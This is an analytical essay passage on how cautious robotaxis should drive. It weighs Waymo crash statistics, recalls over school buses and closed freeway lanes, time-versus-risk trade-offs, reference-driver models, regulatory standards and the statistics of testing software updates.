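A common criticism of cautious self-driving cars is that they brake when nobody expects it, so other drivers run into them. The IIHS data provide little support for this. In crashes between two vehicles, the study found:

| Type of rear-end crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
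| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60% (35% to 103%) |
| The car hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9% (2% to 37%) |

Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate over the same distance, a 40% reduction. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher than the human rate. The data are therefore strong evidence against a large increase in rear-end crashes, but they don't firmly establish a decrease.

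Waymo's cars are hit from behind less often than human drivers' cars, and the reduction in their other crashes is even larger. Being hit from behind therefore makes up a larger share of Waymo's reportable crashes (20%) than of human drivers' (11%), which may make the criticism seem plausible. Waymo's cars also rarely hit the vehicle ahead, so the other driver ran into the Waymo in 13 of their 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes.

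The study can't show whether cautious cars are hit from behind more often in minor bumps. Across all companies, the researchers judged 209 of 262 rear-end incidents too minor to report, and people report such bumps too rarely to provide a good human rate for comparison.

The data also contain slight evidence that self-driving cars sometimes contribute to being hit. Among the 53 reportable rear-end crashes across all companies, the self-driving car hit the vehicle ahead in three but was the likely or possible main contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes, it may have been mainly responsible without hitting the vehicle ahead, for example by stopping abruptly.

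Caution can prevent some rear-end crashes and cause others. A long gap ahead lets a car brake gently, but a stop for a harmless object surprises the driver behind. The 40% figure combines both effects. It also compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, so it doesn't show whether a bolder Waymo would get hit more or less often than a cautious one.

### Crashes since the change

The IIHS data end in December 2024, months before the incidents that Bindley describes. They suggest that Waymo's earlier, more cautious driving was safe, but they are not evidence that the newer style is safe.

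Waymo has published later figures, all of them cumulative. EVMagz reported its results up to June 2025, and the others come from Waymo, Waymo (2026) and its current safety data. Each percentage is a reduction compared with Waymo's estimate for human drivers, whoever was at fault:

| Driverless miles | Serious-injury crashes | Airbag crashes | All injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 million (to June 2025) | 91% fewer | 79% fewer | – |
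| 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220 million (to March 2026) | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 270 million (to June 2026) | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

A cumulative figure can hide a recent change, but the period from July 2025 onward can be estimated separately. Waymo estimates that it has had 357 fewer airbag crashes than expected, which implies about 435 expected crashes and 78 actual ones. If the expected rate per mile stayed constant, about 32 of the 78 happened before July 2025 and 46 afterwards. The reduction would be about 84% for the later period, slightly better than the 79% before it.

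So if assertive driving made airbag crashes more common, other improvements more than offset the increase. The estimate is rough, because human drivers' crash rates differ between cities and Phoenix's share of Waymo's new miles fell from 48% to 26%. Mid-2025 is also an approximate date for the change in driving style.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of assertiveness. Waymo added cities and released other software changes during the same period, and any of these could have affected the crash rate. Analysts have also raised the limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Raw federal crash counts don't isolate the effect either. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents, so a drop in reports after that date doesn't mean the cars crashed less.

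To isolate the effect of assertiveness, Waymo could run a cautious version and an assertive version on the same streets during the same weeks. Waymo's figures imply about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in that rate, each version would need to drive about 640 million miles. At the four million miles a week that Waymo has reported, the test would take about six years. Comparing how often each version brakes hard or passes too close would be faster but less conclusive.

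### Few confirmed cases of a misjudged gap

Individual incidents can sometimes show what went wrong when crash totals can't. If an assertive car crashes after taking too small a gap, or breaks a rule to save time, its driving style is a likely cause. But if the software interprets the situation incorrectly, a cautious car might make the same mistake.

Investigators have not attributed any of Waymo's prominent incidents of 2025 and 2026 to too small a gap. The most serious incident that might fit that explanation happened in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board have opened investigations. Waymo's traffic violations at stop signs and on U-turns fit an assertive style better, but none of the cases that Bindley describes led to a crash. The largest groups of official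 cases, which involve school buses and closed freeway lanes, have more complicated causes.

### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while the signals were still on.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, which include buses. A 20 August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car forward to clear the way.

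The mistake therefore came from an attempt to avoid obstructing others, which was also Ludwick's reason for making the cars more assertive. But the feature was older than the August release, and the recall report attributes its failure to the new prediction method. A bad forecast thus made a sensible rule for saving time dangerous. The report gives no indication that Waymo's work on assertiveness caused the problem.

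The software fix did not end the violations. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. On 24 November, Topka (2025) emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that five incidents in November came after Waymo said it had updated its software. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 incidents by mid-January, the latest on 12 January.

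In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's fix for cars illegally passing buses had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Either the fix was incomplete or something else was causing the cars to pass buses.

Waymo reported no collisions from the original fault and told Axios that its updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers. The comparison with human drivers could be true even if violations continue, but checking it would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered and how many they passed.

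### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. The company described the first cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cover the later ones.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
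|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began to resume service on 25 June |
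| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | Waymo updated its software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | California banned Waymo from its freeways two days later |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the October and November cases. The danger was mainly to the people working in the closed lanes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

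The stated causes don't support blaming assertiveness. According to Waymo's first recall report, the cars failed to recognise construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, a car may have entered a closed lane to avoid another hazard, which would be misplaced caution. Wilkins quotes a similar official description from November of the cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

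A more cautious car could still have done less harm after making the mistake. Waymo's June update therefore made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. It also made them better at recognising these zones and let remote staff help more. The later incidents show that these changes were not enough.

### Police officers and flooded roads

The DMV also cited an incident during a police traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that officers in a traffic break weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back the cars behind them while other crews clear debris or deal with a crash. A Waymo car tried to pass the police and briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

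The car's basic mistake was to treat police who were controlling traffic as vehicles it could pass. An assertive driving style may have contributed, since assertive drivers overtake slow vehicles. Hogan also found his first traffic break confusing, but he stayed behind the police because they seemed to want him to. A planner that slows down in unfamiliar scenes would also have stayed behind them.

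On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for the closed lanes, and the company was still working on a permanent fix. The other, for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand, followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signals until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

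An earlier recall comes closer to a case of too little caution. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might detect a lane too flooded to drive through and slow down without stopping.

### The time cost of the freeway ban

After the California ban became public, Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where they had been available: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Cars there now have to use slower streets. During the earlier restriction, eWeek noted that such detours may lengthen trips, and that people in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow robotaxi rides before Waymo began freeway service.

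Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The delay the ban causes is unrelated to the size of the gaps the cars accept. Better recognition of these hazards could therefore save passengers more time than bolder merging would, at least on trips that would normally use a freeway.

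### Other operators

Other robotaxi companies provide much less evidence, because they publish few or no mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox between 2021 and 2024, including those with a human supervisor in the car. Without knowing how far the cars drove, nobody can use these counts to compare the companies' crash rates.

Of Cruise's 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation, 12 were T-bone crashes, in which the front of one vehicle hits the side of another, compared with 11 of Waymo's 64. T-bone crashes can happen when a car enters an intersection with too small a gap or when another driver runs a red light. The researchers considered the self-driving car a likely or possible main contributor in 22% of all Cruise's crashes and 16% of Waymo's. Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco, while nearly half of Waymo's crashes were in Phoenix,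 so the differences may be due to the streets instead of the software.

Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The car moved when it should have stayed still. As with the closed lanes, the problem was not that it accepted too small a gap.

Tesla lets users of its supervised driving system choose between calmer and more assertive driving styles. In principle, comparing crash rates between these settings would test the effect of assertiveness more directly than comparing companies. But people who choose a faster setting may also drive on different roads, at different times or with less attention. All users are also supposed to intervene when the car makes a mistake, so the crash rates would reflect their driving as well as the software's. A fair test would require assigning the settings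 at random and recording the miles driven with each.

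## Choosing and testing how cautious a car should be

Engineers can get a car through junctions faster by letting it accept smaller gaps or act on less certain forecasts. If this adds any risk of a crash, someone has to decide whether the saved time is worth it.

### Hours saved per added crash

Suppose that a less cautious setting saves 4 seconds at each junction and adds one crash per million junctions. (Both numbers are invented.) With one passenger in the car, it saves 4 million seconds over a million junctions, or about 1,111 hours per added crash. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad the crash is. A crude way to compare the two is to measure the harm in hours as well:

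| Added crash | Hours lost | Net result over a million junctions | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dented bumper, with time for repairs and paperwork | 20 | 1,091 hours gained | One crash in 18,000 junctions |
| Injury that takes a month to heal | 720 | 391 hours gained | One crash in 648,000 junctions |
| Death of someone with 40 years left to live | 350,400 | 349,289 hours lost | One crash in 315 million junctions |

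A setting would add crashes of varying severity. If one in every 315 were fatal, the deaths alone would cancel out all the saved time. A company therefore needs to know both how many added crashes to expect and how severe they would be.

The same setting can sound acceptable or alarming depending on how someone describes it. Waymo's published figures imply about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.34 per million junctions if a car meets two such junctions per mile. A setting that raised this rate by 20% would add 0.068 injury crashes per million junctions and save about 16,300 hours for each one added. Someone could describe it by either the 20% increase or the hours saved per added crash.

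The number of people who save time also matters. If a car has one passenger and three people are waiting in cars behind it, the setting may save four times as many hours as it would for the passenger alone. If the car is empty and nobody is behind it, the only possible gain is picking up its next passenger sooner.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

A faster turn saves time for the car's passengers and the traffic behind them, but much of the added risk can fall on other people, such as a pedestrian crossing the road that the car turns into, or a cyclist in the oncoming lane. They have no airbags and gain nothing from the faster turn. They also can't opt out of the risk, as a passenger can by taking another taxi.

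A fall in total injuries can hide a rise in injuries to one group. Suppose a setting prevents ten injuries a year to people in cars, because fewer impatient drivers overtake dangerously, but causes four more injuries a year to cyclists. The total still falls by six. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes that self-driving cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which would count against this setting.

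People who defend accepting some risk to save time can point out that everyone on the road already does it. Bin Firoz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Driving is Hard* that drivers may tolerate delays but rarely compromise on safety. But a driver who takes a 6-second gap instead of waiting for a 10-second one accepts slightly more risk to save time, and a society that refused every such trade would have to set speed limits at walking pace.

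Slow robotaxis may also cause crashes indirectly, by sending people back to their own cars. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. Suppose a less cautious setting raised Waymo's rate by 10% but attracted new passengers. If those passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, total crashes would fall once they added about 5% to Waymo's mileage. This reasoning doesn't apply if they would otherwise have taken a bus or walked.

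The main objection to the trade is that no one person receives all the time saved. Saving 4 seconds at each of 315 million junctions adds up to 40 years, but no passenger gains more than a few minutes a week, while one person loses 40 years of life. The company that chooses the setting also profits from faster trips and bears little of the physical risk.

This objection doesn't rule out every trade of safety for time. If it did, it would also rule out ordinary driving. But it is a good reason to limit the added risk for each group of road users, not only the total, and to look first for ways to save time without adding risk. If better forecasts or a contingency plan would save the same 4 seconds, nobody should have to accept more risk for them.

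### Which driver to compare the car with

The least demanding benchmark in common use is the average crash rate of all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If these drivers covered a tenth of all miles and had 40% of the crashes, everyone else would crash at two-thirds of the average rate. A car that only matched the average would then crash 50% more often than a sober, attentive driver.

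How much bolder a company can make its cars depends on the safety standard they have to meet. By Teoh and colleagues' estimate, Waymo could triple its rate of police-reportable crashes and still do slightly better than the average driver. If regulators instead required a company to make its cars as safe as it can, they would allow no increase.

*Automated vehicles* proposes the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which excludes impaired and distracted people. In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it, with some wanting a higher one. In government-commissioned workshops, members of the public found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, but were more willing to accept it once they understood that it meant better than average.

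Officials in Britain and the Netherlands are trying to define "careful and competent" driving through behaviour. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority describes a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter training as an examiner. Examiners can observe behaviour before a car goes into service, whereas crash statistics are available only afterwards. But a car may drive as well as a person for an hour without understanding a flooded road or a police officer's signals, which the person probably would. It therefore needs tests of situations that examiners take for granted with people.

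A standard based on the safest achievable system would change whenever the technology improved. Taken literally, it would favour a car that never leaves the depot, so it would also have to require a minimum level of service. The British government rejected a standard higher than "careful and competent" driving, partly because nobody had defined one and partly because it might delay the safety benefits of self-driving cars. One respondent warned that overly cautious cars could provoke people to drive aggressively.

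### Waymo's simulated reference driver

A reference driver is a computer model of how a good human driver would handle a particular conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced one called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It estimates when such a driver would respond and what evasive action they would take. Real drivers sometimes look away, so NIEON is a higher standard than the average driver.

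In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared Waymo's software with the NIEON model in simulated versions of real fatal collisions. In the 16 conflicts that the software entered, it removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%, so the software left less than half as much risk. The test measured responses to other drivers' dangerous moves, so it doesn't show how often a bolder car would create a conflict by taking too small a gap.

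Waymo (2026) has since introduced a fuller model called ReD, short for Reference Driver, which it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON focuses on when a person would react. ReD also simulates how the person's expectations change and which manoeuvre they choose, in a repeating cycle:

1. The model updates its beliefs about what other road users intend.
2. It accumulates surprise when events don't match those beliefs.
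3. It chooses to brake, swerve or do both, and then observes how the situation changes.

ReD is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low. The usual measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability someone gave an event. If a driver is 90% sure that an oncoming car will slow down, the surprise is 0.1 if it does and 2.3 if it doesn't.

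Waymo uses the ReD model to assess how well its software avoids crashes. Engineers can recreate a real crash in simulation and compare how the model and the software handle it. The model needs no hand-written rules or human annotation, so they could run it on thousands of scenarios.

ReD is more useful than NIEON for judging caution because it can also simulate how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict. For example, a car that turns into too small a gap and then brakes very well may score well in a test of last-second reactions, but a ReD simulation could show that a competent driver would have waited.

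Someone still has to decide how cautious the reference driver is. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023), which models everyday driving with the same theory, proposes reference trajectories that are optimal for a given set of preferences. Those preferences should reflect local driving norms. If engineers give the model a stronger preference for progress, it will accept smaller gaps, and so will any car that only has to match it. Waymo also has an interest in the outcome, since it helped build the model used to judge its cars. It has released research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can examine the method.

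### Legal standards in Britain, the UN and California

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which ministers must consider when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The June 2026 draft makes careful and competent driving the minimum standard. The consultation closed on 9 September (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). BIBA (2026), an association of insurance brokers, expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

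The draft says that self-driving vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, with no stated exception for keeping traffic moving. The Highway Code itself allows some flexibility, such as letting drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. The draft also says that any human data used for comparison should come from drivers who follow the rules, so a company would have trouble defending a minor violation by showing that most people commit it.

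In June 2026, the United Nations adopted vehicle rules that require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The rules have two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries with different approval systems. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft global regulation set no numerical limits on risk. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The United States supported work on the global regulation, but Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law.

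A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers use reference drivers, lists of behaviours or both as their standard. The proposal does not rank these approaches, but manufacturers would have to explain their choice.

The UN rules also cover excessive caution. They require compliance with traffic law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes, but they address unreasonable disruption of traffic too. In April, Britain proposed guidance clarifying that waiting at an unprotected turn doesn't break the disruption rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A car behind a double-parked van is a harder case, since waiting may disrupt traffic and crossing the line to pass it may be illegal. National traffic law then largely determines what the car may do.

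California has focused on enforcement. Police can send a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars commits a moving violation, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that officers could start sending notices on 1 July 2026 and that the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. The DMV's announcement mentions no exception for keeping traffic moving. A manufacturer could therefore receive a notice if its robotaxi illegally crosses a double yellow line to get around a delivery truck.

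The new rules also require companies to report hard braking and immobilised vehicles. These reports could reveal some delays that crash reports miss. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations or speed when public safety requires it.

Engineers can program exceptions to traffic rules explicitly. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system in which the basic rule forbids crossing a solid line, but an exception lets the car cross cautiously to pass a stalled vehicle. The system records which exception it used, so investigators can check its reasoning. The survey also discusses the legal defence of necessity, which can excuse breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm. This defence fits swerving to avoid a child much better than taking a shortcut to save 4 seconds.

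### Testing a bolder version before release

Engineers can begin by replaying recorded drives and checking where the new, bolder software chooses differently. If, for example, it goes earlier in 30,000 of a million recorded approaches to junctions, they can concentrate on those 30,000. But replay can't show how the other drivers would have responded to the car going earlier.

Engineers can run the old and new versions of the car's planner through the same situations in closed-loop simulation and compare delays and collisions. The results depend heavily on how willing the simulated drivers are to brake. A useful test therefore repeats each run with drivers who notice the car late or refuse to yield, because a bolder version that is safe only when everyone cooperates isn't ready.

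Some simulators can now create situations that recordings almost never contain. Auganix's *Waymo Launches Generative 3D World Model to Train Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that Waymo adapted Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to generate artificial camera and lidar data. Engineers can use such a simulator to test how a car handles a rare event, but they need other data to know how often the event happens.

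Near misses on real roads provide evidence much sooner than crashes. A European Commission presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs reports how well two measures distinguished crashes from normal driving, using data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A score of 0.883 means that the measure would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

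If near misses happen once every 1,000 miles, each version would need to drive about 430,000 miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in them. Detecting the same increase in injury crashes would take about 640 million miles. But near misses are a less reliable guide to crash risk when the versions differ in how cautious they are. A car designed to accept smaller gaps will come closer to other vehicles, and how much that raises the crash rate depends on how well it controls those gaps. The relationship between near misses and crashes measured for human drivers or older software may therefore not hold for the new version.

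A staged rollout limits the harm from problems that these tests miss. For example, a new version might double the rate of injury crashes, from 0.68 to 1.36 per million miles, without the tests detecting it. Installing it on every car in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would be expected to cause about 5.4 extra injury crashes in two weeks, compared with 0.27 if only 5% of the cars had it. Those cars would have too few crashes to reveal the problem, but they would drive 400,000 miles, enough to reveal a doubling of near misses. Assigning the new version to cars at random would keep differences in streets and weather from distorting the comparison.

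### What a clean record can prove

Even a long drive without a crash proves less than it seems to. If events happen at random with an average rate r per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

California's permit rules require 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for ordinary cars. If a car completes a phase without a police-reportable crash, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate that Teoh and colleagues estimated. Testing over that distance can reveal serious faults, but it can't establish that a car is as safe as a human driver.

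Comparing fatal crash rates takes much more driving. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need 135 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take about eight months at 4 million miles a week. One fatal crash during those miles, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 213 million miles.

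A company whose cars were exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing the 135 million miles without a fatal crash. If its cars were five times as safe, the chance would be about 55%. Failing to reach the target is therefore weak evidence that a car is dangerous. The British government similarly says it is not setting a numerical safety target because early deployments will be too small to show whether a company has met one.

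Frequent software updates make the problem worse. If the fleet gets new software every four weeks, each version drives about 16 million miles. Even if a version has no fatal crashes, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate is one per 5.3 million miles, more than eight times the human rate. The company would expect about 11 injury crashes in the same period, enough to detect a tripling of the injury crash rate but not a 20% increase.

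Adding up the miles from many versions gives a tighter bound, but only on their average rate, so one dangerous version can go unnoticed among nine safe ones. An earlier version's record is still useful if engineers can show that an update changed very little. For example, if they change only the gap that a rule-based planner needs for a left turn, they can focus new tests on left turns and rely on earlier evidence for motorway driving. This is much harder to justify for a neural network, because retraining it to turn left sooner may also change how it merges or responds to a pedestrian.
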